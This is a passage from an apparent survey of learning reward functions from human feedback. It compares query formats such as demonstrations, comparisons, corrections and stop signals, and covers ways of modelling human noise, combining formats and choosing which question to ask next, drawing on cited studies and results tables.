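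Comparisons took longer than demonstrations or thumbs, and marking the best part took longest of all (p < 0.01). Participants felt more confident in their demonstrations and thumbs than in their other answers. They rated comparisons as more mentally demanding than thumbs, and marking as the most demanding. They still preferred comparisons to thumbs, ranking demonstrations first and marking last.

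Koppol and colleagues also measured mental load indirectly by asking participants to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. People reacted more slowly while demonstrating than while giving a thumbs up or down, so demonstrations may have taken more attention than participants realised, though their hands were also busy. Overall, reaction times did not match the ratings of mental effort, which the researchers suggest is because slower formats gave people more chances to respond to the circle.

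Another 72 people used equivalent formats to caption photographs, with typing a caption as the "demonstration". They liked thumbs best, then comparisons, then typing, and again put marking last. The order of preference therefore depends on the task. Koppol and colleagues group corrections and stop signals with marking, because all three involve judging parts of a trajectory, but tested only marking. A stop signal takes one button press, so it may well be easier than marking.

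The interface probably matters as much as the format. Landing a spacecraft with four keys takes little physical effort, but guiding a robot arm by hand takes much more, as Merker and colleagues found.

Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) collected demonstrations from ten people in a version of Lunar Lander where the landing pad could be off to one side. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Koppol and colleagues did not train a learner on their participants' answers, so it is unknown whether the demonstrations people felt confident about were also the most useful.

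Other work at the time had the same gap. Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021) surveyed the field in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* and found no work that had directly studied how differences in effort between formats affect what the machine learns. They also found no common measure of how much effort teaching takes. Time doesn't capture how hard the work is, and ratings of mental load vary enormously between people.

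A fairer and more useful test gives each format the same amount of the person's time, instead of the same number of queries. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) did this with two interfaces, one for comparing pairs of behaviours and one for exploring and comparing groups of them. Participants spent 21 minutes with each. In seven of ten sessions, the group interface led to better behaviour. This is weak evidence for groups, because a result at least that favourable would occur about 17% of the time if the two interfaces were equally good.

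Fatigue can also carry over from one format to the next. In Shankar and colleagues' study of adults with paralysis, one participant gave free comments straight after the long session of comparisons and reported unusually high effort and frustration. This participant's ratings alone made free comments look slightly worse than the questionnaire on both measures. A system that mixes formats could have the same problem, since a tiring query may lower the quality of the answers that follow it.

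### Are people noisy-rational at all?

The discussion of β in this section has so far assumed that people make random mistakes around their true preferences. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, reject that assumption. They argue that feedback depends on the person, the situation and the moment. A novice may be able to judge a performance but not give one, and a doctor may assess a machine's advice more carefully than someone using a phone assistant would. Anyone's energy and motivation can also change during a session. If they are right, there may be no single β for a format, and the best format may differ between users.

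The paper is a position paper with no experiments, but other work shows the kind of mistake it describes. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports that five volunteers compared clips of robots with each clip's true score displayed above it. In some pairs, most of them preferred the lower-scoring clip, because high-scoring behaviour can look clumsy or indirect. Collecting more answers would not average this out. It is also unclear whether the volunteers were wrong, since they may have wanted a robot that moves gracefully. Calibrating against a known reward function would count their taste as error and assign them a lower β.

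Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated demonstrators with systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an inflated sense of control over chance events. When the learner treated these demonstrators as noisy-rational, its estimate of the reward function was sometimes worse than if it had ignored them and kept its prior.

But when the learner knew the exact bias, most of the biases could make demonstrations more informative than perfectly rational ones. Suppose two drivers are stuck behind a slow car, and only one cares much about speed. If both plan far ahead, both might stay in lane, so their driving doesn't show which one cares about speed. If both plan only a short way ahead, the one who cares about speed pulls out to overtake, which reveals the preference. Even a learner that knew only the type of bias, and not its strength, could do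 better than one that assumed random mistakes.

Hong and colleagues prove that in tasks with continuous actions, a small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the learned reward function. However small the difference between the assumed model and the person's actual behaviour, there is some possible person for whom the squared error in the learned reward function is more than half the largest possible.

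The proof uses a hypothetical person who, under one reward function, strongly favours exactly the actions in the data. The favoured range is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour barely changes. A learner using the ordinary model cannot tell that those actions point to that reward function.

Real people are unlikely to be so perverse, and Hong and colleagues also prove a reassuring result. It requires the logarithm of the probability of each action to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, which roughly means that it has a single smooth peak. Then

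E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · D

where θ* is the true reward function, θ̃ is the learned one, c measures how sharply the probabilities curve, and D is the average difference between the person's behaviour and the model in the situations the person encounters. Halving D halves the limit on the error, so improving the model is worthwhile even if it never becomes perfect.

Hong and colleagues checked this with simulated biases and with the ten Lunar Lander players. They trained a program to imitate the players, then moved the learner's model of human play step by step from near-perfect play towards that imitation. The error in the learned reward function shrank as the model improved, with no sudden failures. This is encouraging, but the learner only had to infer the position of the landing pad. The theory also assumes that the data would identify the right reward function if the model were correct,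 and the concavity condition fails in a simple navigation problem they describe.

### What a fitted β can absorb

Ghosal and colleagues argue that fitting β can make the noisy-rational model good enough even if people are not noisy-rational. They simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, who cared too much about the most intense moment of a trajectory, or who were too optimistic or pessimistic about chance. For the first two types, fitting β generally reduced regret compared with assuming β = 1.

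They also combined short-sightedness with the focus on intense moments. On a scale where 0 is as good as knowing the true reward function and 1 is as bad as random behaviour, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases. The standard errors are around 0.1, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

This fits with the harm that Chan and colleagues found. A learner that estimates a very low β gives the answers little weight, and at β = 0 the answers leave its prior unchanged. Fitting β can therefore limit the harm when the model describes a person badly.

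For excessive optimism and pessimism, the fitted β did no better than the default. A short-sighted person chooses almost at random between actions that differ only in their distant results, so their behaviour looks a lot like ordinary noise. An optimist confidently and repeatedly pursues an unlikely outcome, which does not look like noise. For strong optimism, no combination of β and reward function matched the simulated behaviour well. The best β also varied a lot between reward functions, so a β calibrated on one would often be wrong for the one the learner wanted to infer.

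A model can also fit behaviour well without identifying the reward function. With extremely short-sighted demonstrators, the best β hardly varied and the noisy-rational model matched the behaviour closely, but it matched equally well under nearly every reward function. A learner with the correct model of short-sightedness did better, so the demonstrations contained information that a learner could not extract using the noisy-rational model.

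Fitting β also works better for some formats than others. It helped with short-sighted comparisons, though over a narrower range, and made little difference for short-sighted stop signals. Other biases may not affect every format. Someone who misjudges gravity will give bad demonstrations of Lunar Lander but can still see which of two finished landings was better. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that a learner could switch to a format that the person's bias doesn't affect, which may be more practical than modelling the bias.

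Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge a weakness of calibration, which is that it assumes researchers can get someone to adopt a given reward function and that the person will then err as they would with their own preferences. If β changes as people tire or learn, as Lindner and El-Assady expect, an estimate from the start of a session will become outdated. Ghosal and colleagues note that a learner could instead estimate β and the reward function together from ordinary answers, but they did not test this.

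### Mistakes that come from divided attention

A single β per format also can't describe someone who attends to some features and neglects others. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own coefficient:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(β₁w₁Φ₁(ξ) + β₂w₂Φ₂(ξ) + …)

Suppose someone guides the coffee robot carefully enough to keep the cup upright but forgets about the laptop. Their demonstrations pass the laptop at varying distances, so a learner with a single β infers that the laptop doesn't matter to them. Lowering β would only make the learner give less weight to the careful part of the demonstrations. The demonstrations can't distinguish a person who doesn't care about the laptop (w = 0) from one who forgot about it (β = 0), because the formula contains only the product of β and w, which is zero in both cases.

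Merker and colleagues' method looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were attending to them. The robot names those features and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations with this explanation than with no guidance or after watching the robot.

Their later study of the coffee robot applied the same idea to comparisons. Before some sets of questions, the robot told its 12 participants which feature it was unsure about and asked them to focus on it. The explanation improved the learned reward functions (p < 0.001), made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and reduced overall workload (p = 0.002). The researchers told the robot which feature was neglected, so a robot that had to identify it itself might do less well. But the result shows that error and effort depend on how the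 robot presents a question as well as on the question's format. Basu and colleagues' pilot also suggests this, since people seemed to compare more reliably when they also had to give a reason.

Directing a teacher's attention to one feature can hurt learning if the teacher then ignores the others. Participants overall showed no significant preference for explanations. One liked balancing the features, and another wasn't sure how much priority to give the named one. In simulations where the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first, but performance declined with further questions. The simulated teacher answered as though no other feature existed, so the learner found out which way the laptop mattered but not how much it mattered compared with keeping the cup upright.

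## Learning from several formats at once

A learner that accepts several query formats could use each to make up for the weaknesses of the others. For example, someone who can't land a spacecraft with four keys may still recognise a good landing, and someone who stops a robot shows it what to avoid but not what to do instead. The learner also needs a rule for how much each answer counts. Researchers have tried multiplying probabilities, adding penalties and averaging separate reward models, and different rules can produce very different behaviour from the same answers.

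### One reward function behind every answer

The Bayesian rule assumes that a single reward function R explains everything the person does. If D₁, D₂ and so on are the answers in each format, then

P(R | D₁, D₂, …) ∝ P(R) · P(D₁ | R) · P(D₂ | R) · …

Each factor after P(R) is the usual likelihood for its format, so comparisons use the Bradley–Terry formula and demonstrations use the step-by-step one. To add a format, the designer only has to supply its likelihood.

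The rule also determines the relative weight of each format, so nobody has to choose it by hand. In the earlier delivery example, a demonstration of five correct steps multiplied the odds that the person cares about the destination by about 17. Suppose the person also compares two runs and picks the better one. Someone who cares about the destination would do this 73% of the time, and someone who doesn't would do it half the time, so the answer multiplies the odds by 1.46. It would take seven or eight such comparisons to match the demonstration.

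The number of comparisons needed to match a demonstration depends on β. If β were 0.5 for the demonstration instead of 1, the same five steps would multiply the odds by only 6.7, and five comparisons would have the same effect. So β acts as a weight, and a learner with the wrong β for one format will give that format too much or too little influence.

### When answers share a mistake

Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if the answers are independent given the reward function, so a mistake in one answer can't make a mistake in another more likely. Suppose the coffee robot's user wrongly believes that the cup is empty and so ignores spills in five comparisons. With β = 1 and one unit of reward at stake each time, each answer multiplies the odds of the wrong reward function by about 2.7, and all five together multiply them by about 148. But all five answers reflect the same mistaken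 belief, so together they should get little more weight than one.

Corrections break the assumption in another way, because each one can respond to the last, as when someone straightens a cup that their own push has tilted. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* therefore assigns a probability to the whole sequence of K pushes:

P(ξ₁, …, ξ_K | R) ∝ exp(Σ α^(K−t) · R(ξₜ) − γ · Σ ‖aₜ‖²)

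Here aₜ is push number t, ξₜ is the trajectory after that push, and the γ term stands for the person's effort. With α below one, later trajectories count for more, so a push that tilts the cup matters little if the next one fixes the problem. The researchers tested this on people in an online simulation and with real robot arms, and it worked better than treating each push separately or looking only at the final trajectory.

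Sequences make the calculation harder, because the denominator covers every series of pushes the person could have made. The researchers approximate it using the best possible series for each candidate reward function, which the robot works out in advance. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023) uses real people's corrections to compare ways of handling such denominators. A sampling method called Double Metropolis–Hastings gave more accurate reward estimates and robot behaviour closer to what people wanted.

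The assumption of a single reward function can fail too. Bansal and colleagues, who found that people's ratings and comparisons often disagree, also asked people to rate two responses side by side on the same 1-to-7 scale used for single responses. The two sets of ratings implied different orders for 58% of 500 pairs. Many of these pairs were probably tied in one set, and people disagree even when the format is the same. But the researchers suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see two responses together. If so, the formats reflect slightly different reward functions, and multiplying their likelihoods produces a compromise that may not match either.

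### Adding up penalties

A full posterior is hard to compute for a neural network, so Mehta and Losey add up penalties instead:

L(θ) = L_demonstrations(θ) + L_corrections(θ) + L_rankings(θ)

θ stands for the network's weights, and each part of the loss uses the Bradley–Terry penalty, −log P. A correction should get a higher reward than both altered copies of itself, as a demonstration should, and the motion it replaced. For rankings, the pairs come directly from the ranked items.

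This resembles the logarithm of the Bayesian product, but the person never judged the altered copies. If a designer has the program use 100 pairs from demonstrations and 10 from rankings, demonstrations count ten times as much, however many of each the person gave. Mehta and Losey gave their three formats equal importance. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, instead weight each format roughly by the total length of the trajectories people favoured. They reason that a thousand comparisons should probably outweigh one demonstration. Both choices are defensible, and they differ most when one format supplies far more data than another.

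Brown and colleagues treat every answer as a partial ranking. As in the Plackett–Luce model, the person picks each trajectory over those ranked below it. A demonstration ranks above the trajectories the machine has produced, so the model need not sum over every possible trajectory. People can also demonstrate failures, which rank below the machine's trajectories.

With simulated teachers, Brown and colleagues' method did much better than the usual sequence of learning from demonstrations and then adjusting the result with comparisons. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it reached a true reward of 5,650, while the best version of the usual sequence reached 1,540. Both had the same demonstrations and comparisons, but only Brown and colleagues' method could also use a ranking of the demonstrations, which may explain some of the difference.

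Mehta and Losey tested whether variety helps by giving simulated teachers six interactions with a robot arm. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons led to lower regret than six interactions in one format or three in each of two formats (p < 0.05). The robot received all its demonstrations at once but updated its reward function after each correction. Mehta and Losey attribute the good results of corrections to these updates, so timing may explain part of the mixture's advantage over demonstrations alone.

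They then ran a study with 15 people, who taught a seven-jointed robot arm to carry a cup close to a table, to keep away from the user, or to scoop and pour. Each person taught one task four times, using a different learning method each time and giving each method six answers. Mehta and Losey's method received two answers in each of its three formats. An imitation method and an inverse reinforcement learning method each received six demonstrations, and a method developed for Atari games received two demonstrations and four comparisons.

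Mehta and Losey's method had lower regret than the inverse reinforcement learning and Atari methods in all three tasks. It also had lower regret than imitation when the arm had to keep away from the user (p < 0.05 for each comparison). Participants judged that it had learned the task better than the other three methods had, but their ratings of how much they liked giving different kinds of feedback did not differ significantly between methods. Nobody taught Mehta and Losey's method with only one format, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from mixing formats.

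Bayesian inference can still be the better choice when the features are known. In another simulation, 500 teachers each gave one demonstration and ten comparisons for a task with three features. A Bayesian learner given all three had lower regret than Mehta and Losey's network. When the Bayesian learner lacked one feature, its regret rose as it received more comparisons, because it fit every answer using only the other two. Adding a format doesn't solve this problem, since the learner will fit the new answers in the same way.

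### Averaging separate reward models

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained a separate reward network for each format and combined the networks' predictions. They used six formats in ten simulated environments, including walking and running robots, a robot arm and highway driving. Four were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The fifth was descriptions, for which a program grouped similar states and actions into clusters and gave each cluster a score, as though a person had said how good that kind of situation is. The sixth was comparisons between two clusters.

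Each network learned from 10,000 trajectory segments of up to 50 steps, or from 10,000 clusters. Simulated teachers gave all the answers and at first made no mistakes. Other formats matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Descriptions and comparisons of clusters generally did best, although demonstrations did best for a simulated swimming robot.

These results favour formats that are easy for a program but hard for a person. Each description gave the average true reward of a cluster, and few people could put a number on 10,000 combinations of joint positions and movements. Comparisons also held up relatively well when the researchers supplied fewer answers, while ratings and descriptions did noticeably worse. (That test may have been unfair to ratings and descriptions, because the researchers kept the rating scale and clusters they had worked out from the full data.)

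To combine the networks, Metz and colleagues first put their predictions on a common scale. They subtracted each network's running average and divided by its standard deviation. One version then took a plain average, and another gave more weight to networks that seemed more certain:

combined reward = Σ (μᵢ / σᵢ) / Σ (1 / σᵢ)

Here μᵢ is network i's prediction, and σᵢ is the disagreement among several versions of that network. In HalfCheetah, the combined reward matched the best single format. In Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, it did no better than the average single format, and sometimes worse. The combination used six times as many answers as any one network, so even matching the best format in HalfCheetah is a modest result.

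Including the weakest format may have worsened the combination's performance. In earlier trials on HalfCheetah, corrections performed worst, and every pair of formats without them did better than either format alone. Combinations of three formats also improved considerably without corrections.

A plain average can go wrong because it includes estimates that have no evidence behind them. Suppose the true weights on distance from the laptop and distance from the user are both 1, and the coffee robot starts by treating 1 and −1 as equally likely for each. Comparisons reveal both weights. Demonstrations in a room with no laptop reveal only the weight on distance from the user, so the demonstration network's estimate for the laptop stays at 0. Averaging the two networks' estimates gives 0.5 for the laptop and 1 for the user, so the robot gives the laptop half the importance it should. Multiplying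 the likelihoods avoids this because the demonstrations are equally probable whatever the laptop's weight is, so they leave the estimate from the comparisons at 1.

Giving more weight to networks whose predictions are more certain should reduce the problem, but only if the measure of certainty is accurate. Metz and colleagues suspect that their measure may not have been accurate.

### A shared posterior for four formats

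Baur and colleagues apply the Bayesian rule to neural networks in their method, MAVRL, which combines comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stop signals. One network gives each state and action a mean reward and a variance. During training, the program draws rewards from these bell curves, calculates how probable the person's answers would be, and adjusts the network to maximise

Σ E[log P(Dₘ | R, Q)] − λ₁ · KL(q ‖ p) + λ₂ · T

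The first term is the unweighted sum of the log-likelihoods of all the formats. KL measures how far the learned distribution q is from the prior p, so this term discourages confident predictions that the answers don't support. T encourages agreement between the reward network and the network that estimates action values, so the reward for a step should be close to Q(s, a) − γ · Q(s′, a′), where s′ and a′ are the next state and action.

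The researchers still have to tune λ₁ and λ₂ and specify how noisy the person is in each format, but they don't have to decide how many comparisons a demonstration is worth. They point out that with one demonstration and 25 comparisons, any such weighting would generally be arbitrary.

In a small grid world, each format revealed different parts of the reward function. Demonstrations provided information about the expert's paths, and stop signals about danger. Ratings reliably identified the goal but gave little information about the squares around it. Comparisons covered more of the grid, but the learner sometimes gave high reward to squares that trajectories often crossed on the way to better ones. When the learner used every format, it recovered the true reward function much more accurately.

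Learning from the formats jointly also worked much better than averaging separate models. On the scale where 100 matches a program trained on the true reward, MAVRL scored 100.0 in a grid world with cliffs, while averaging scored 54.9. The scores were 95.3 and 47.3 in a grid world with traps, and 93.5 and 59.9 in Lunar Lander. The gap was much smaller in a grid world with sparse rewards, where MAVRL scored 100.0 and averaging scored 94.1.

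### Variety or more data?

An answer in a second format can be more useful than another answer in the first. In the earlier example with three routes, repeating the demonstration of route A leaves the feasible set at 32% of the disc. If the person instead follows the first demonstration by comparing routes B and C, the set shrinks to 25%. But using only comparisons, A with B and then B with C, also leaves 25%, so mixing formats does not always beat asking well-chosen questions in a single format.

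Many experiments don't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of more data. In Baur and colleagues' main test, the mixture for each grid world contained 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stop signals and one demonstration, while the learner that used only comparisons had only the 64 comparisons. The researchers therefore ran another test in which every learner had the same total number of answers, 256 in Lunar Lander and 64 elsewhere.

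| Environment | Main test, best single format | Main test, all four | Equal budget, best single format | Equal budget, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world with cliffs | 84.1 (stop signals) | 100.0 | 61.6 (ratings) | 61.9 |
| Grid world with sparse rewards | 95.0 (demonstrations) | 100.0 | 70.0 (comparisons) | 52.9 |
| Grid world with traps | 78.3 (comparisons) | 95.3 | 74.5 (comparisons) | 46.3 |
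| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | 99.7 (demonstrations) | 97.9 | 99.8 (ratings or stop signals) | 99.8 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 100.0 (ratings) | 100.0 | 100.0 (any) | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 93.5 | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 112.4 |

With equal budgets, the four-format mixture lost its advantage in the grid worlds. The difference was clearest in the world with traps, where comparisons alone did much better than the mixture. In the other two grid worlds, the standard errors are about 10 to 12 points, so the differences could be due to chance. Acrobot and CartPole were too easy to reveal differences between the formats.

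Some pairs of formats did much better than the full mixture. With the same total of 64 answers, demonstrations and ratings together scored 99.1 in the world with cliffs and 88.2 in the one with sparse rewards, more than any single format. This is good evidence that combining formats can help when they suit each other. But the researchers found the best way to divide the answers between formats by using the true reward function, which a real learner wouldn't have.

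In Lunar Lander, the learner did worse with more formats. It scored 115.7 with 32 demonstrations, but 93.5 when it also had 256 answers in each of the other three formats. With exact calculations and a correct model of the teacher, extra answers shouldn't make behaviour worse on average, so the drop probably comes from the method's approximations or from the difficulty of training a program on the learned reward.

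The grid-world scores may also be sensitive to training settings. In the sparse-reward world, demonstrations alone scored 95.0 in the main test, where the learner had only one demonstration, but 60.7 in the equal-budget test, which allowed more.

How well a mixture performs also depends on the measure. With equal budgets in the world with traps, the four-format mixture produced the reward function closest to the true one, as measured by EPIC, but the resulting behaviour was among the worst.

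Brown and colleagues found no clear best combination either. When they combined comparisons with demonstrations, they used half as many of each as when they tested that format alone. The combination had the highest average score in HalfCheetah, but demonstrations alone did best in Lunar Lander and for a four-legged robot. Several of these differences are small compared with the standard errors. The strongest argument for the combination is that it avoided the worst failures. In a cliff-walking task, it scored 670, while comparisons alone scored −252. Someone who doesn't know which format suits a task might reasonably use both.

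Sometimes a second format can supply information that the first can't provide in any quantity. Zhao and colleagues, for example, needed ratings to put their separate rankings of three types of painting on a common scale. They first estimated each painting's quality from the comparisons with Elo, a method best known for ranking chess players. After each pass through the data, they moved certain paintings, called anchors, towards the ratings that experts had given them:

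new q = old q + α · (target − old q)

Here q is a painting's estimated quality, and α sets how strongly the rating affects it. The anchors were paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on. The researchers fitted a final formula to the anchors and used it to convert every q into a score from 1 to 5.

When Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation with a version of the Bradley–Terry model, the two sets of scores differed by 0.157 points on average. Without the anchors, the average difference was 0.282. The scores therefore don't depend much on the ranking method, but they could still be inaccurate, because both calculations used the same anchors.

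### When one format is unreliable

Mixing formats might also protect the learner from bad answers. Baur and colleagues tested this by making simulated teachers much less reliable than the learner assumed. For example, they generated comparisons with β = 0.01 while the learner assumed β = 5, so the learner treated nearly random answers as reliable. The table shows how much of its normal score the learner kept when one format was unreliable.

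| Unreliable format | Cliffs, that format alone | Cliffs, all four | Sparse rewards, that format alone | Sparse rewards, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 79% | 90% | 25% | 90% |
| Ratings | 72% | 100% | 51% | 100% |
| Stop signals | 35% | 100% | 22% | 90% |
| Demonstrations | 19% | 38% | 10% | 50% |

The mixture was robust to unreliable comparisons, ratings or stop signals, but not to unreliable demonstrations. In the world with traps, it kept 77% of its score when the demonstration was unreliable and at least 96% in the other three cases. In the worlds with cliffs and sparse rewards, making all four formats unreliable at once lowered the score about as much as making only the demonstrations unreliable.

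One likely reason is that random comparisons contradict each other and partly cancel out. The learner had only one demonstration in each grid world, so no other demonstration could contradict it. The learner also assumed β = 10 when the true value was 0.1, so it treated nearly random steps as deliberate choices. Estimating β separately for demonstrations, as Ghosal and colleagues recommend, might prevent much of this harm.

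Metz et al. and Baur et al. used only simulated teachers, so their results don't show how well these combinations work with people. Baur et al. made one format unreliable and left the others intact, but a real person's mistakes may affect several formats. Mehta and Losey describe a case where a second format would help, in which someone who can't reach across a table always stops a demonstration too early but can still compare two trajectories that go all the way. They suggest that a robot could learn which of a person's formats are biased. But someone who thinks that the coffee cup is empty could make the same mistake in every format, and all their answers would then support the same wrong reward function.

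## Choosing the format of the next question

A learner that accepts several formats needs a rule for choosing the next one, and the simplest rule is a fixed order. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) introduced DemPref, in which the person gives one or more demonstrations and then the robot asks for comparisons. Even a clumsy demonstration narrows the possible reward weights to a rough region, and each comparison then tests a trade-off within it.

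### One demonstration, then comparisons

After the demonstrations, DemPref's belief about the weights w is

P(w | demonstrations) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · Σ Φ(ξ))

where the sum runs over the demonstrations ξ. This is the noisy-rational formula without its denominator, which makes the belief easy to compute. But the robot then infers that the person wants whatever features the demonstration had a lot of, even if every alternative had just as much of them.

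Palan and colleagues first used simulated teachers in driving, Lunar Lander and a reaching task for a Fetch robot arm. With one demonstration, the learner needed ten comparisons to reach an accuracy that, without any, took about 30 in driving, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 in the reaching task. Three demonstrations worked better than one in Lunar Lander, and early on in driving, but worse in the reaching task. Good demonstrations are harder to produce in that task, and three poor ones made the learner more confident of the wrong weights.

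In another version, the person ranks two new trajectories together with their own demonstration, and the winner replaces the demonstration in the next question, so every question includes at least one reasonable trajectory. In simulated driving, this helped most when the original demonstration was poor. Ten questions then made the learner as accurate as well over 25 ordinary comparisons would have, compared with about 20 when the demonstration was good.

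Palan and colleagues then asked 15 people to teach a real Fetch arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person taught the robot twice. In one session, they gave five demonstrations by steering the arm with a keyboard, and an inverse reinforcement learning method learned from those alone. In the other, they gave one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers had chosen these numbers so that a simulated teacher would do about equally well with either method.

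Participants judged that the robot did the task better when it had learned from both formats, and they preferred that system for future use (p = 0.02 for each). Many had struggled to steer the arm. The robots that learned only from demonstrations often gave too much weight to avoiding the block, and some never reached for the goal when the block was closer than it had been in training. Participants did not find the mixed system easier to use (p = 0.3), and several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each comparison. The study is good evidence that comparisons can make up for poor demonstrations, but nobody taught the robot with comparisons alone, so it doesn't show that the demonstration was worth asking for.

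A year earlier, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) had used the same order for a different reason in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained a program to imitate human players of nine Atari games, then improved it using comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In the basic version, the reward network learned only from the comparisons. The demonstrations were meant to get the program far enough into a game to produce clips worth comparing.

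Demonstrations were essential in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where programs made no progress from comparisons alone. In Q*bert, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single game, brought a significant improvement. But demonstrations worsened performance in Enduro, which the human expert played poorly. In Private Eye, comparisons worsened performance unless the researchers also generated extra ones automatically by ranking clips from the demonstrations above the program's early attempts. In most of these experiments, a simulated teacher answered according to the game's score, and in some, human contractors answered.

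### The case for demonstrations first

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, set out to prove that a robot that is going to collect both formats should start with demonstrations. They split the total information into two parts:

total = information from the demonstrations + information the comparisons add to it

The first part is the same no matter when the person gives the demonstrations. The second part is at least as large when the robot chooses its comparisons after the demonstrations as when it chooses them before, because it can avoid asking about what the demonstrations have already shown.

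Suppose the coffee robot doesn't know whether its user cares about the laptop, elbow room, both, or neither. The four possibilities are equally probable, so the robot has two bits of uncertainty. The user will give an error-free demonstration in a room with no laptop, which will show whether they care about elbow room. If the robot asks for a comparison before the demonstration, a question about either preference seems to be worth one bit, so it may ask about elbow room. The demonstration then adds nothing new, and the robot learns one bit in total. If the robot waits until after the demonstration, it asks about the laptop and learns both bits.

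The argument assumes that the robot has no influence over the demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues' learner, by contrast, chooses where each demonstration starts. Such a learner could use earlier comparisons to pick a better starting point, so the first part of the total would also depend on the order.

Another assumption is that each answer depends only on the reward function and the question. Someone who has just watched 15 pairs of trajectories might give a better demonstration because they understand the task, or a worse one because they are tired. The robot must also have the right model of the person, including β, because it uses that model to identify informative comparisons.

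The last assumption is that the comparisons chosen after the demonstrations are the most informative ones available. This is true by definition for a single comparison, but it may not be for several, because the robot picks them one at a time and the best next question doesn't always lead to the best series. The proof is therefore complete only for a single comparison or for a robot that can plan the whole series, and such planning is generally infeasible.

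Bıyık and colleagues also tested the order on simulated teachers, using 100 random reward functions in each of four tasks. The teachers gave one error-free demonstration and answered 15 comparisons. The learned weights were slightly but consistently more accurate when the demonstration came first. Leaving out the demonstration reduced accuracy much more than giving it later did, especially when there were few comparisons.

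The theorem covers only the order in which to collect a given set of answers. It doesn't show that asking for a demonstration is a better use of someone's time than asking for another comparison. Which is better depends on how reliable the person is in each format, and Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations when β is low. Bıyık and colleagues note that if the robot can actively choose among several formats, the best order may depend on how informative each one is and how much time or effort it takes.

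### Asking for the most informative format

A robot can also choose the order of formats as it learns. Jeon and colleagues propose calculating each format's expected information gain, as a learner does for individual comparisons, and asking for feedback in the format with the highest gain.

The earlier example with three routes shows how the best format can change. Suppose the user never errs and the robot starts with no information about the weights. Any of the three routes might be the best, so a demonstration has an expected gain of 1.55 bits, while a comparison of any two routes gains one bit. The robot asks for a demonstration, and the user takes route A. Another demonstration from the same place would gain nothing, but comparing routes B and C would still gain 0.77 bits. This is less than a full bit because B is now the more likely answer. The robot therefore switches to comparisons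 without having been programmed to follow that order.

Jeon and colleagues also found that demonstrations were the better choice early on and comparisons later. They used simulated grid worlds where the reward depended on the colours of the squares. For each of 50 true reward functions, the learner had ten rounds of questions. It asked them in four layouts, and the researchers measured its regret in four others. Learning from both formats led to lower regret than learning from demonstrations alone, whose benefit soon levelled off. It also took fewer rounds than learning from comparisons alone.

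The simulated teacher in this experiment never erred, so each answer ruled out some reward functions. The learner picked the question that would leave the fewest, rather than using information gain. It scored demonstrations by the average number that would remain, but comparisons by the worst-case number. This stricter standard for comparisons favoured demonstrations, so the order may partly reflect the scoring rule.

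### Four formats with a price on each

Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, in *INQUIRE*, a paper from 2022, put selection by information gain into practice with four formats: demonstrations, corrections, comparisons, and ratings of a single trajectory as good or bad. Their robot chooses each query as follows:

1. It samples trajectories from its current state by taking random actions. It also keeps a sample of possible weights.
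2. It computes exp(β · reward) for every trajectory under every set of weights, with β = 20 for all four formats.
3. It uses these numbers to work out how probable each answer to each query would be. It can show any pair of sampled trajectories for a comparison, or any one of them for a correction or rating. There is only one demonstration query, since the person can demonstrate anything.
4. It finds the query with the highest expected information gain in each format.
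5. It divides each of these gains by the logarithm of that format's cost, and asks the query with the highest result.
6. After the answer, it adjusts every set of weights in the sample to fit all the answers so far.

The last step moves each set of weights towards the best fit, and the robot uses the remaining differences between them to measure its uncertainty. Those differences depend partly on when the fitting stops, so the step doesn't produce a true posterior. According to a later thesis on the system, the researchers stopped the fitting early to keep the sets of weights spread out.

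Fitzgerald and colleagues assumed costs of 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a rating. Taking the logarithm of these costs makes the differences much smaller. The table shows how many bits each format must provide to match a one-bit comparison, under their rule and under plain division by cost.

| Format | Assumed cost | Bits needed, dividing by log cost | Bits needed, dividing by cost |
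|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 20 | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| Correction | 15 | 1.18 | 1.50 |
| Comparison | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rating | 5 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

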